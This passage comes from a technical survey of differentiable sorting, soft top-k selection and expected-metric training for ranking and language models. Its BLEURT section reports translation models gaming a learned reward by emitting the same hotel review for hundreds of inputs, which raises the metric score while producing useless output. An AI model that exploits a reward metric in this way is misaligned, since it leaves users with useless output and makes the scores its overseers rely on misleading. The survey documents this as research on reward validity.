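The two tests have 60 problems between them, so the lead of 5 points over GRPO is about three problems. All the tests were in mathematics. The new loss seems to be responsible for the gain in AUC, because adding only CAPO's filter to GRPO didn't improve AUC. The filter was still necessary for stable training, since accuracy stalled or fell without it. The theory gives less support for the logistic loss in particular. Gao and Zhou's guarantee also covers the hinge loss if every response is definitely right or wrong. Their results also assume a fixed set of data, but here the data are the model's own responses, which change as it trains.

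AUC doesn't measure whether answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. CAPO compares only responses to the same question, so it doesn't directly make confidence comparable between questions, a weakness mAP shares in image retrieval. A model that declines to answer below a fixed confidence needs that comparability. Even so, CAPO gave more accurate answers than the other methods when models could decline.

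*Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires a model's confidence in better responses to exceed its confidence in worse ones by a fixed margin, much like the hinge loss. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) considers using a metric for selective prediction, where a model may decline to answer, directly as the reward, and finds two problems. The metric penalises errors but provides no signal for correct answers, and its value depends on the ranking of all the questions, which can't be determined from a small batch.

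## Soft sorting and soft ranking, 2019–2026

SoftRank and ApproxNDCG each smooth an item's rank and put the result into a metric's formula. A metric that needs something else, such as the contents of the first ten places, requires a second approximation. From 2019, researchers tried smoothing the sort itself, so that one differentiable operation could serve any metric that depends on a sorted list. The operation also suits networks that sort or select items partway through their calculations. Prillo and Eisenschlos (2020), in *SoftSort*, point out that the earlier soft ranks are not easily used this way, because they approximate each item's position and not the sorting operation.

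### Sorting as matrix multiplication

A permutation matrix P represents a ranking as a square table of zeros and ones, with a row for each place in the list and a column for each item. An entry is 1 if that item occupies that place. In the four-item example the ranking is B, A, C, D:

| Place | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
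| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying P by a column of item values puts the values in the order of the ranking. The gains of A, B, C and D are 7, 0, 1 and 0, and multiplying by P reorders them to 0, 7, 1 and 0, to which NDCG's discounts can be applied. AP and recall can be computed from yes-or-no labels reordered the same way. A differentiable version of P is therefore enough for all of these metrics.

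Every entry of P is 0 or 1. Each row adds up to 1 because a place holds one item, and each column adds up to 1 because an item fills one place. All soft sorts allow fractions, so an item can be 70% in second place and 26% in third. They differ in whether the rows and columns still add up to 1, and in whether the largest entry in each row still corresponds to the right item.

### NeuralSort and SoftSort

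Aditya Grover and colleagues introduced NeuralSort in 2019. It starts from an exact rule for finding the item in place i of a list of n, which is the item j with the largest value of

cᵢⱼ = (n + 1 − 2i) · sⱼ − Σ |sⱼ − sₗ|, summed over all items l

For second place in the example, this value is −0.3 for A, −0.6 for B, −0.4 for C and −1.3 for D, so A is second. NeuralSort replaces "the largest" with a softmax, which raises e to the power of each value and divides by the total:

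NeuralSort: P(i, j) = e^(cᵢⱼ/τ) / Σ e^(cᵢₗ/τ), summed over all items l

SoftSort gets a similar matrix more simply. It sorts the scores in the ordinary way, then compares every item's score with the i-th largest score, s₍ᵢ₎:

SoftSort: P(i, j) = e^(−|s₍ᵢ₎ − sⱼ|/τ) / Σ e^(−|s₍ᵢ₎ − sₗ|/τ), summed over all items l

An item with exactly the i-th largest score gets the most weight in row i, and the others get less the further away their scores are. At τ = 0.1 the example becomes:

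| Place | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.047 | 0.935 | 0.017 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.696 | 0.035 | 0.256 | 0.013 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.256 | 0.013 | 0.696 | 0.035 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.017 | 0.001 | 0.047 | 0.935 | 1 |
| Total | 1.016 | 0.984 | 1.016 | 0.984 | 4 |

Each row adds up to 1, and the largest entries in the rows still give the order B, A, C, D. Both methods guarantee these properties at every temperature, provided no scores are tied. They don't guarantee that each column adds up to 1, and here the columns for A and C each total slightly more. Prillo and Eisenschlos regard this as a minor loss when the aim is only to sort.

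NeuralSort and SoftSort both fill in an n-by-n table for a list of n items, so time and memory grow with the square of the list's length. In Prillo and Eisenschlos's tests, SoftSort ran faster than NeuralSort and needed about as many training steps.

### NDCG from a soft sort

The columns matter more when the matrix is used to compute a metric. Multiplying the SoftSort matrix above by the gains gives soft gains of 0.343, 5.131, 2.490 and 0.167 for the four places. With NDCG's usual discounts, these give 0.642, compared with a true value of 0.644. At τ = 1 the same calculation gives 0.711, well above the true value, even though the ranking hasn't changed.

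Part of the excess comes from the column totals. At τ = 1, A's column adds up to 1.06 instead of 1, and since A has most of the gain, the list's total gain grows from 8 to 8.48. In *NeuralNDCG*, Pobrotyn and Białobrzeski (2021) built an NDCG loss from NeuralSort and found that column totals above 1 make the loss behave oddly near the scores where true NDCG jumps. They correct the totals with Sinkhorn scaling, which alternately divides the rows and the columns by their totals until both add up to 1. They stop after 30 rounds, or earlier if every total is within a millionth of 1.

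The table applies both soft sorts to the example, with and without that step. NeuralNDCG is the last row.

| Soft sort used in NDCG | τ = 0.1 | τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| SoftSort, unscaled | 0.642 | 0.711 |
| SoftSort, scaled | 0.630 | 0.671 |
| NeuralSort, unscaled | 0.642 | 0.795 |
| NeuralSort, scaled | 0.631 | 0.680 |

Scaling removes most of the excess at τ = 1, but both scaled values are still above 0.644. The rows and columns of a scaled matrix all add up to 1, so by Birkhoff's theorem it is a weighted average of permutation matrices. Scaled soft NDCG is therefore a weighted average of the true NDCG of different rankings, and can't exceed 1. As τ rises, it approaches the equally weighted average over all 24 possible rankings, which is 0.671. The model's actual ranking scores below that average, so blurring raises its score, but blurring would lower the score of a better-than-average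 ranking. Anyone monitoring training with the soft metric would therefore overestimate bad rankings and underestimate good ones.

Cutting NDCG off at a given rank is easier with a soft sort than with ApproxNDCG. To compute NDCG@10, Pobrotyn and Białobrzeski keep only the first ten rows of the soft permutation matrix. ApproxNDCG needs a second smoothing step for the cutoff, as smoothed recall@k does.

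### Transport, projection and sorting networks

NeuralNDCG repairs the columns after the soft sort. A method that Marco Cuturi and colleagues published in 2019 builds the requirement in from the start, by treating sorting as a transport problem. Give each place a target value, with y₁ the largest and yₙ the smallest, and suppose that moving an item's weight to a place costs half the squared distance between its score and the target. The cheapest plan that fills every place sends the highest score to the highest target, the next to the next, and so on, which is the sorted order. Adding a reward for spreading the weight makes the plan soft:

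minimise Σ P(i, j) · (sⱼ − yᵢ)²/2 + ε · Σ P(i, j) · log P(i, j), with all rows and columns adding up to 1

Here ε is a temperature. Sinkhorn's alternating division solves the problem approximately, starting from a table with entries exp(−cost/ε). With T rounds, the computation grows as T × n², and the gradient has to pass back through every round. Correcting the columns makes the row maxima unreliable. At high ε, the highest-scoring item can be the largest entry in the rows for several top places, so taking each row's maximum may pick the same item twice.

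Blondel, Teboul and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Differentiable Sorting and Ranking*, avoid the n-by-n table altogether. They work with the vector of ranks, which for four items is some ordering of the numbers 1 to 4. All such orderings are the corners of a solid called the permutahedron, and ordinary ranking always lands on a corner. The soft ranks are instead the closest point of the whole solid to the negated, rescaled scores:

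soft ranks = the point r in the permutahedron that minimises ‖r + s/ε‖²

Once the scores are sorted, the only step left in finding that point is to pool neighbours whose scores are too close together, a standard problem known as isotonic regression. The total work grows as n log n, the same as for sorting alone, and passing a gradient back takes time proportional to n.

Applied to the example, the method gives these soft ranks:

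| ε | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 2.25 | 1 | 2.75 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 2.33 | 1.33 | 2.67 | 3.67 |
| 1 | 2.45 | 2.15 | 2.55 | 2.85 |

The ranks stay in the right order at every ε and always add up to 10. At ε = 0.05 they equal the exact ranks and their gradient is zero, whereas a sigmoid's gradient becomes tiny but never reaches zero. At ε = 0.2 only A and C have merged, so A's soft rank depends on C's score but not on B's, even though B is the item A needs to overtake. B's score starts to affect A's soft rank only once ε passes about 0.23, so the usual trade-off between staying close to the exact ranks and getting a useful gradient has a threshold here.

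Blondel and colleagues found that they did not need to tune ε when training a model to rank labels, because the model can rescale its own scores. For top-k classification, they had to map the scores to a fixed range and tune ε.

Differentiable sorting networks, from Felix Petersen and colleagues in 2021, soften a sorting algorithm step by step. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of comparators, each of which takes two values and outputs the larger and the smaller. The soft version mixes them:

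soft max(a, b) = a · σ((a − b)/τ) + b · σ((b − a)/τ)

and the soft min uses the opposite shares. Each comparator also mixes two rows of a matrix, and since no weight enters or leaves, the rows and columns of the final matrix add up to 1.

With the logistic σ in this formula, raising one score can lower the soft max. When B is 0.8 and τ = 0.1, raising A from 0.50 to 0.51 lowers the soft max from 0.7858 to 0.7849, because A's share of the mixture grows faster than A's score does. A gradient that follows such a comparator can push a score the wrong way. *Learning with Differentiable Algorithms* (Petersen, 2022) gives conditions under which soft comparators are monotonic and have bounded error, and reports substantially better results on ranking tasks from networks that meet them.

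| Method | Rows add up to 1 | Columns add up to 1 | Order kept | Growth in work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralSort | Yes | No | Yes, in the row maxima | n² |
| SoftSort | Yes | No | Yes, in the row maxima | n² |
| Optimal transport | Yes | Yes | Row maxima may repeat | T × n² |
| Permutahedron | No matrix | No matrix | Yes, in the soft ranks | n log n |
| Sorting network | Yes | Yes | Row maxima may repeat | n² (log n)² |

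The growth rates are a poor guide to running times on short lists. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Fast Top-K Selection for Large-Scale Recommendation*, timed a forward and backward pass on a graphics processor. NeuralSort took 5.6 milliseconds for 5 scores and 5.4 for 1,000, and SoftSort took 4.8 and 4.3, so fixed overheads account for nearly all their running time. The sorting network's time rose from 12 milliseconds to 13.8 seconds over the same range. On much longer lists, memory is the limit. One n-by-n table for 100,000 scores has ten billion entries and takes 40 gigabytes in 32-bit arithmetic, and these methods need several such tables.

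### Soft top-k and its budget

Many systems need only the best k items, in any order. A video platform narrows millions of candidates to a few hundred before a slower model evaluates them, and some language models send each token to a few of their many expert subnetworks. Hard top-k selection gives the chosen items a weight of 1 and the rest 0, while a soft version gives every item a weight between 0 and 1.

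Adding up the first k rows of a soft permutation matrix gives such weights. Zhu and colleagues object that this makes relevant items compete. If A and C both belong in the top two, training pushes up the entries for both in row 1, even though that row must sum to 1. A perfect solution still exists, with A in one row and C in the other, but the gradients conflict during training.

Struski, Bednarczyk and colleagues (2025), in *LapSum*, skip the matrix and use a threshold b:

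weight of item i = F((sᵢ − b)/τ), with b chosen so that the weights add up to k

F is the cumulative Laplace distribution, a sigmoid-like curve made of two exponential pieces: F(x) is e^x/2 below zero and 1 − e^(−x)/2 above it. Lowering b raises every weight, so exactly one value of b gives a total of k. With most curves, finding b would take repeated guesses, each requiring a pass over all the scores. Because F is made of exponentials, running totals over the sorted scores give the sum of the weights with b set to each score, and a quadratic equation then gives the exact b. Time grows as n log n and memory as n.

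With k = 2 and τ = 0.1 in the example, b is 0.45 and the weights are 0.985 for B, 0.697 for A, 0.303 for C and 0.015 for D. The weights add up to 2 but are spread across all four items. If weight stands for a limited resource, such as computing time or slots on a page, the fixed total keeps average use within the limit, but a device with only two physical slots still can't run the soft version.

The same weights yield a soft sort. An item's share of second place is its weight in the soft top two minus its weight in the soft top one. For A, this is 0.697 − 0.095 = 0.602. In the matrix of these shares, each row and each column adds up to 1.

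Struski and colleagues compared these operators by training an image classifier on 100 categories. When the loss counted only whether the right category was among the top five, top-five accuracy was 87.0% with optimal transport, 86.8% with LapSum and 84.4% with NeuralSort, but only 5.1% with SoftSort, about what guessing would give. When the loss gave equal weight to the top one, two, three, four and five, SoftSort reached 82.4% and the others were between 86.0% and 87.1%. LapSum did worse than a randomised version of NeuralSort at sorting 15 images of four-digit numbers, getting the whole order right 31.6% of the time compared with 41.8%.

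DFTopK, the method of Zhu and colleagues, gains speed by not requiring the weights to add up to exactly k. It puts the threshold halfway between the k-th and (k + 1)-th largest scores and uses a sigmoid in place of F. A selection algorithm can find those two scores without sorting the rest, so the computation grows linearly with n. With k = 1 in the example, the threshold is 0.65 and the weights at τ = 0.1 add up to 1.08. LapSum moves the threshold to 0.666 so that the total is 1. At τ = 1, the DFTopK total is 1.80.

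Zhu and colleagues tested DFTopK by training a two-stage recommender on RecFlow, a public dataset of logs from every stage of a working industrial system. With DFTopK, it recovered 40.4% of the items it should have kept, against 39.9% with SoftSort, 39.2% with LapSum and 38.2% with NeuralSort. Each figure comes from a single run, so the lead over SoftSort could be due to chance. Stronger evidence comes from a 15-day live test on an advertising system, where replacing NeuralSort with DFTopK raised revenue by 0.57% with the same training data. Using the time saved to train on more rejected items raised the gain to 1.77%, so much of the benefit came from the extra data.

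### From a thousand scores to a billion

In August 2026, Antczak, Książek and colleagues (2026), in *Fast LapSum*, removed most of LapSum's sorting while keeping its exact budget. Only scores near the threshold need sorting, since a distant score contributes to the total through a simple exponential whatever its neighbours are. The method works as follows:

1. Take a sample of about n^(2/3) scores, add Laplace noise and sort the sample. This gives a narrow range that probably contains b.
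2. Pass once over all the scores, adding up the contributions of those outside the range and collecting those inside it.
3. Check that the total weight is at least k at the lower end of the range and at most k at the upper end. If not, widen the range and try again, and after four failures sort everything.
4. Sort the collected scores and solve for b as LapSum does.

The check makes the answer exact however unlucky the sample is, so bad luck costs only time. These are median times for computing the weights on one NVIDIA GH200 processor, in milliseconds:

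| Scores | LapSum | Fast LapSum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 41.5 | 0.92 |
| 10 million | 432 | 1.39 |
| 100 million | 5,241 | 7.24 |
| 1 billion | 55,591 | 122 |

At a billion scores, 60% of the calls needed more than one attempt at the range. DFTopK is still quicker on shorter lists. Including the backward pass, DFTopK took 0.8 milliseconds for 100,000 scores and Fast LapSum took 1.7, but for three million scores DFTopK took 23.1 milliseconds and Fast LapSum took 4.3. Zhu and colleagues describe the typical recommender list as having at most about a thousand items, and at that length neither method has much advantage over SoftSort.

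Antczak and colleagues also measured how far the sum of DFTopK's weights strays from its target, k. With normally distributed scores, a temperature equal to their spread, and k at one-sixteenth of the list, the weights added up to about 3.5 times k at every list size from a thousand to ten million. A lower temperature would shrink that error. The error may be harmless in a loss that only has to push the right items above a threshold, as the advertising test suggests, but it defeats the purpose if the total represents a real limit.

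### Soft selection in training, hard selection in use

Users of a trained ranker see an ordinary sorted list, whichever soft sort its loss used. For a metric such as NDCG, the smoothing gap is the resulting mismatch between the loss and the metric, and one can always check it by sorting the scores and computing the metric.

The mismatch is greater when other parts of the system receive the selected items, because they get a blend of many items during training but k whole items in use. In the example with τ = 0.1, LapSum's soft top-1 selection gives weights of 0.869 to B, 0.095 to A, 0.035 to C and 0.002 to D. Its gain is 0.70, nearly all from A, whereas the deployed system selects only B and gains nothing. With k = 2, soft selection instead understates the gain, giving 5.18 when hard selection gives 7. A later stage that has learned to work with the blend may also do worse on whole items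 than its training loss suggests.

One way to reduce the mismatch is to harden the selection before training ends. Antczak and colleagues did this for 3D scenes made of millions of coloured blobs, of which they wanted to keep 30%. They gave each blob a score, lowered the temperature from 3.0 to 0.1 over 2,000 training steps, and kept the highest-scoring 30%. They then trained those alone for another 18,000 steps, which let the remaining blobs adjust to the absence of the others. Across 13 scenes, image quality fell by an average of 0.05 decibels compared with keeping everything. It fell by 0.26 decibels when they instead kept the blobs that covered the most screen area and gave them the same later training. Learned scores therefore beat that rule of thumb, but the experiment didn't test learned scores without a soft selection, so it doesn't show how much the softness contributed.

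A second approach, the straight-through estimator, uses the hard selection to compute the loss and the soft selection's derivatives to compute the gradient. In code, the weights are

p + stop(h − p)

where p is the soft selection, h is the hard one, and "stop" tells the software to treat the bracket as a constant. The value is exactly h and the slope is exactly that of p. The rest of the system then trains on the whole items it will meet in use. The catch is that the gradient no longer belongs to the loss being computed, so a small step along it needn't lower that loss, and the usual convergence arguments don't apply.

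Antczak and colleagues used this estimator to find small sets of pixels that make an image classifier fail when altered. With 100 pixels, their attack succeeded on 78.6% of images for one classifier, compared with 47.0% for the better of two existing attacks. This is evidence that the estimator can work well, but the attacks differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the estimator improves on purely soft training.

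### A bound on the mismatch

Pu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DIRECTOR*, put a mathematical limit on one form of the mismatch. Their system fills n positions on a video feed from M candidates. A network produces a similarity score S(i, j) for every position i and candidate j. In use, an exact matching algorithm chooses the assignment with the highest total similarity that fills every position and uses no candidate twice. In training, a soft transport plan Γ takes its place, chosen to maximise

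Σ Γ(i, j) · S(i, j) + μ · H(Γ)

where H is entropy, a measure of how widely the plan spreads its weight, and μ is the temperature. Each row of Γ adds up to 1, and each column adds up to at most 1, because most candidates go unused.

The theorem says that the soft plan's total similarity is never higher than the hard matching's, and lower by at most μ · n · log M. The proof is short:

1. The hard matching is one of the plans that the soft problem could have chosen. Its entropy is zero, since it spreads nothing.
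2. The soft plan maximises similarity plus μ times entropy, so its total on that measure is at least the hard matching's similarity.
3. The soft plan's shortfall in similarity is therefore at most μ times its entropy. Each row spreads its weight over M candidates and has an entropy of at most log M, and there are n rows.

In two of the paper's datasets, M is 50 and n is 6, so the limit is 3.9μ per position. If similarities range over one unit, no plan can lose more than one unit per position, so the bound is informative only when μ is below about 0.26. Lowering μ tightens the bound but, as usual, degrades the gradient.

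The bound compares two plans by the network's own similarity scores, which can be wrong. Suppose one position has two candidates, an irrelevant one with a similarity of 0.51 and a relevant one with 0.50. At μ = 0.1, the soft plan gives them weights of 0.525 and 0.475. Its similarity is only 0.005 below the hard matching's, well within the limit of 0.069. But the soft plan has a relevance of 0.475, while the hard matching has a relevance of 0 because it picks the irrelevant candidate. When scores are nearly tied, the similarity gap is small, but a slight change in the scores can change which item is chosen. A small gap therefore doesn't guarantee that the two plans would serve people equally well. The theorem also takes the scores as fixed, so it doesn't establish whether training on the soft plan leads to scores whose hard matching is good.

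Pu and colleagues tested the whole DIRECTOR system instead. Its NDCG@6 on a film dataset was 0.767, against 0.740 for the best competing method, and in a week-long live test on the video platform Kuaishou it raised valid views by 0.52%. DIRECTOR also generates candidate lists and credits each position for the result in new ways, so these gains don't show how much of the soft plan's performance remains after the switch to hard matching. Measuring that would require scoring the soft and hard plans from the same trained network against what viewers found relevant.

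## Training on the expected metric, 1992–2026

Soft sorting gets a gradient by replacing a hard choice with a blend of the options. Another way is to keep the choice hard, sample it from the model's probabilities, and train on the average value of the metric. The metric can stay as it is, because a small change in the model's weights smoothly changes the probability of each output, and therefore the average.

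### The score-function gradient

Let π(y) be the probability that the model produces output y, and M(y) the metric's value for that output. The average metric is

J = Σ π(y) · M(y), summed over all possible outputs y

Its gradient takes three steps:

1. Changing a weight w changes the probabilities but not the grades, so ∂J/∂w = Σ M(y) · ∂π(y)/∂w.
2. By the chain rule, ∂π(y)/∂w = π(y) · ∂log π(y)/∂w.
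3. Substituting, ∂J/∂w = Σ π(y) · M(y) · ∂log π(y)/∂w. This is the average of M(y) · ∂log π(y)/∂w over outputs sampled from the model.

Training can sample a few outputs, grade them, and raise the probability of each in proportion to its grade. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, named this family of methods REINFORCE and proved that the average update follows the gradient of the expected grade. Statisticians call ∂log π(y)/∂w, the gradient of an output's log-probability with respect to the weights, the score function, a term unrelated to an item's score.

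Suppose a model has two possible outputs, a right answer graded 1 and a wrong one graded 0, and gives the right answer with probability p = σ(s) = 0.2. If π is the probability of the sampled output, the derivative of log π with respect to s is 1 − p = 0.8 for the right answer and −p = −0.2 for the wrong one. Williams also allowed training to subtract a baseline from every grade. This doesn't bias the gradient, because the derivative of log π, called the score function, averages to zero over the model's outputs.

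| Sampled output | Probability | Update, no baseline | Update, baseline of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Wrong | 0.8 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Average | | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Standard deviation | | 0.32 | 0.24 |

The average matches the exact derivative, p(1 − p) = 0.16, but the standard deviation of a single sample is larger than that. Without a baseline, using grades of 10 and 11 instead of 0 and 1 would leave the average at 0.16 but raise the standard deviation to 4.3.

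Training on the expected metric suits metrics that grade a whole text, because the score-function gradient requires only the grade, whether it comes from unit tests, a reward model or an alignment test. One can smooth NDCG's formula, which is written in terms of ranks, but a set of unit tests has no such formula, since changing one character can make a program crash.

GRPO samples a group of answers to each problem and uses their average grade as the baseline, so a group that is all right or all wrong produces no update. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, about 85% of groups of 16 contain no right answer. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's grades. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, even after this division, a step equals the standard deviation times the difference between the average score functions of the right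 and wrong answers. Without the division, the multiplier would be the standard deviation squared. For 16 answers, the standard deviation is 0.5 when half are right, 0.24 when one is right and 0 when all get the same grade.

*DAPO* (2025) deals with this by sampling extra problems and discarding those whose answers all got the same grade, which takes more computing time. According to *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025), getting at least one success and one failure on a problem with success rate p takes 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 samples on average, which is 3 at p = 0.5 but about 100 at p = 0.01.

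The smoothing gap can also return if the deployed system always gives its most probable output. The model above then gets a grade of 0 at p = 0.49 and 1 at p = 0.51, while J barely changes. If users receive sampled outputs instead, J is the expected grade of those outputs.

### Sampled rankings and perturbed scores

The usual random model for rankings is Plackett–Luce, which fills the list from the top, choosing each item from those remaining with probability proportional to e^s. In the four-item example, B comes first 34% of the time, A 25%, C 23% and D 17%. The expected NDCG is 0.675, compared with 0.644 for the sorted list. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 0.1 makes the sampled rankings less varied and lowers the expected NDCG to 0.631. Adding Gumbel noise to the scores and sorting gives the same distribution, so Calauzènes and Usunier's smoothed loss is an expected metric of this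 kind.

If a sampled ranking scores well only because of its first item, plain REINFORCE also makes the order of all the other items more probable. PL-Rank, which Oosterhuis introduced in *Computationally Efficient Optimization of Plackett-Luce Ranking Models for Relevance and Fairness* (2021), uses the fact that the gain at a given rank depends only on the items placed at or above that rank. It also uses the metric's formula to calculate what an item would have contributed at a higher rank.

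Suppose there are two items, only first place counts, and the relevant item takes it with probability 0.2. REINFORCE without a baseline gets an update of 0.8 from the 20% of rankings that are right and nothing from the rest, while PL-Rank gets 0.2 from the 80% that are wrong and nothing from the rest. Both average 0.16, but PL-Rank's standard deviation is 0.08 instead of 0.32. At a probability of 0.8 the standard deviations swap, so in this example PL-Rank helps most when the ranking is bad. *Learning-to-Rank at the Speed of Sampling* (Oosterhuis, 2022) presents a later version that computes the unbiased gradient in time comparable to sorting.

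Berthet, Blondel and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with Differentiable Perturbed Optimizers*, generalised the idea of adding noise to any procedure that makes a discrete choice by optimising something, such as sorting or finding a shortest path. The method adds noise of size ε to the inputs, runs the ordinary procedure many times and averages its outputs. With normally distributed noise d, the derivative of that average is

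(1/ε) × average of f(s + ε·d) · d

where f is the original procedure, which needs no derivative of its own. The result is a soft choice that later parts of a network can use, whereas REINFORCE supplies only the gradient of the final grade.

Choosing the noise level ε involves the same trade-off as choosing a temperature. Suppose f is 1 if A outranks B and 0 otherwise, A's score is 0.3 below B's, and noise is added only to A's score. The slope of f's expected value with respect to A's score is 0.04 at ε = 0.1, 0.81 at ε = 0.3 and 0.38 at ε = 1. At ε = 0.1, A outranks B in only one sample in 740, so an estimate of the slope from a few dozen samples will usually be zero.

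### Translation metrics as rewards

Machine translation was an early large-scale test of the expected-metric approach. Translation models normally learn to predict each word of a human reference translation from the correct words before it. In use, they must continue from their own words, including any mistakes, and researchers judge them by metrics such as BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with the reference. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) credits Ranzato and colleagues with pointing out weaknesses of this training in 2015. They trained their own models partly with REINFORCE.

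A popular alternative was minimum risk training, which Och proposed in 2003 and Shen and colleagues adapted to neural networks in 2016. In its common form, it samples several translations of a sentence, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and maximises the average metric weighted by the rescaled probabilities. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) proved in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* that this does not maximise the expected metric, because rescaling keeps only the relative probabilities of the sampled translations. Probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01 become 0.67 and 0.33, and so do probabilities of 0.0002 and 0.0001. The objective therefore rewards the model for making the better translation more probable relative to the other, even if it almost never produces either.

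Choshen and colleagues also doubted that REINFORCE's gains came from the metric. They gave every word the same reward, which makes the expected update zero, and took one training step from each of 10,000 word distributions. The distributions still tended to concentrate further on words that were already likely. For example, if one of two words has a probability of 0.9, nine updates in ten raise its score by 0.1 and one in ten lowers it by 0.9, so most single steps make the likely word likelier even though the average change is zero. Subtracting a baseline equal to the average reward would have cancelled these updates, so the test is evidence only against versions of REINFORCE without such a baseline.

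In simulations with an informative reward, the best word earned 2, ten initially likely words earned 1, and the rest earned nothing. The best word became the most probable within 100,000 steps only if it had started as the second most probable. In a real German–English system, when the correct word was not already ranked first, it was ranked fourth or lower about half the time. Training that system on expected BLEU raised its test score only from 30.31 to 30.73.

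Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018) had more success in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, setting a new record on a Chinese–English benchmark, although they too found the training unstable. But a higher BLEU score didn't necessarily mean better translations. *Neural Machine Translation* cites a 2016 system whose BLEU gains from reinforcement learning did not show up in human evaluation.

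Neural-network metrics agree better with human judges on ordinary translations, but training on them can fail far more badly. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) used minimum risk training to fine-tune conventionally trained translation models on each of six metrics. When they trained an English-to-German model on BLEURT, a network that compares a translation with the reference, its BLEURT score rose by 15% while its BLEU score fell by 100%.

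A translation model trained on BLEURT, a learned metric, produced the same German text praising a hotel's location and helpful staff for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, and a near-identical text for another 386. The hotel review scored 0.87 on BLEURT when the reference was "123" and 0.90 when it was "a". Yan and colleagues found many hotel reviews in the translation training data, which probably made the model more likely to generate such sentences. A German–English model trained on BARTScore, another learned metric, repeated "Mallorca!" over and over.

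Ordinary testing would miss this validity gap, because conventionally trained translation models don't produce hotel reviews at random. The collapse wasn't universal. Training on BLEURT for translation into English kept the other metrics steady or improved them. Training on COMET, a learned metric that also reads the source sentence, raised COMET by 13% on English–German and lowered BLEU by 15%, though the drop in BLEU could reflect legitimate rewording. Yan and colleagues made training more robust by combining several metrics, or by adding back the ordinary word-prediction loss.

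### One attempt or many

Unit tests can check a program, and a simple comparison can check the final answer to a mathematics problem. If a system can check answers when people use it, it can try several times and keep one that passes. The matching metric is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds:

pass@k = average over problems of 1 − (1 − p)^k

where p is the chance of solving a problem in one attempt. Maximising it can produce a very different model from maximising pass@1. Suppose a model has two methods and picks one at random for each attempt. Method X always solves 70% of the problems, and method Y always solves the other 30%.

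| Attempts using X | pass@1 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 87.1% |
| 53% | 51.2% | 99.6% |

The first row is the best possible for pass@1, and the last is the best for pass@8. With eight attempts, trying both methods works better than using only one, but a user who sees only one answer would much prefer the first model.

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, turned this kind of example into a theorem. If each of a model's methods solves some problems that no other method can, every update that raises pass@1 lowers the success rate on at least one problem. If the hardest problems also depend on methods with below-average success, the original model must have a higher pass@k than the trained one at large k. Liu concludes that reinforcement learning cannot expand the set of problems a model can solve. But the theorem takes the list of methods and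 their success rates as fixed, so it rules out learning a new method by assumption.

The pattern does occur. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, attributes it to problems that the original model rarely solves. Correct solutions to these problems may disappear before training has sampled them often enough to reinforce them. On a competition mathematics test, Zhou's remedy, which anchors training to the original model, beat GRPO on both pass@1 and success over many attempts.

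Training directly on pass@k carries the opposite risk, that pass@1 will fall. For one problem with success rate p, the gradient of pass@k is the gradient of pass@1 multiplied by k(1 − p)^(k−1), so both gradients point in the same direction. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) explains how they can still conflict across problems. In its example, an easy problem has a success rate of 0.86 and a hard one 0.10. The two look alike to the model but have opposite answers, so improving one damages the other. At k = 10, the easy problem gets a weight of about 0.0000002 and the hard one 3.9. A single training step raises average pass@10 from 0.83 to 0.95 and lowers average pass@1 from 0.48 to 0.46.

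They then trained a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters on pass@8 in five runs. Pass@8 rose from 83.8% to 85.5%, while pass@1 fell from 70.1% to 67.7%. The gradients of the two metrics were almost unrelated at first and grew more opposed as training went on.

Larger models show the same trade-off. Tang, Zheng and colleagues (*Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, 2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on competitive programming. Walder and Karkhanis (*Pass@K Policy Optimization*, 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter one on mathematics and on the easier puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract reasoning. The table gives the percentage of held-out problems solved after training for one attempt (k = 1) and for eight (k = 8).

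| Test | pass@1, trained for 1 | pass@1, trained for 8 | Many attempts, trained for 1 | Many attempts, trained for 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (100 attempts) | 26.2 | 20.6 | 39.8 | 51.8 |
| Mathematics (16 attempts) | 51.2 | 48.6 | 56.8 | 61.9 |
| ARC puzzles (16 attempts) | 3.3 | 29.7 | 8.0 | 43.1 |

On the ARC puzzles, training for eight attempts gave far better results than ordinary training, even when the model was scored on a single attempt. Ordinary training had stalled because the model almost never succeeded, which is an optimisation gap, and Walder and Karkhanis think the pass@k objective helped by encouraging exploration. In mathematics, they avoided the trade-off by training for eight attempts up to step 1,500 and for one attempt after that, which improved the many-attempt results without reducing pass@1.

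Training on pass@k can also lose its signal. Walder and Karkhanis sample 16 answers to a problem and average over every possible group of eight. Once nine answers are right, every group contains at least one of them, so right and wrong answers earn the same credit and the problem provides no further training signal. There is also no signal if all 16 answers are wrong, whatever the value of k.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes an objective that keeps some weight on easy problems. It builds on an identity that *RL2ML* (2026) also sets out:

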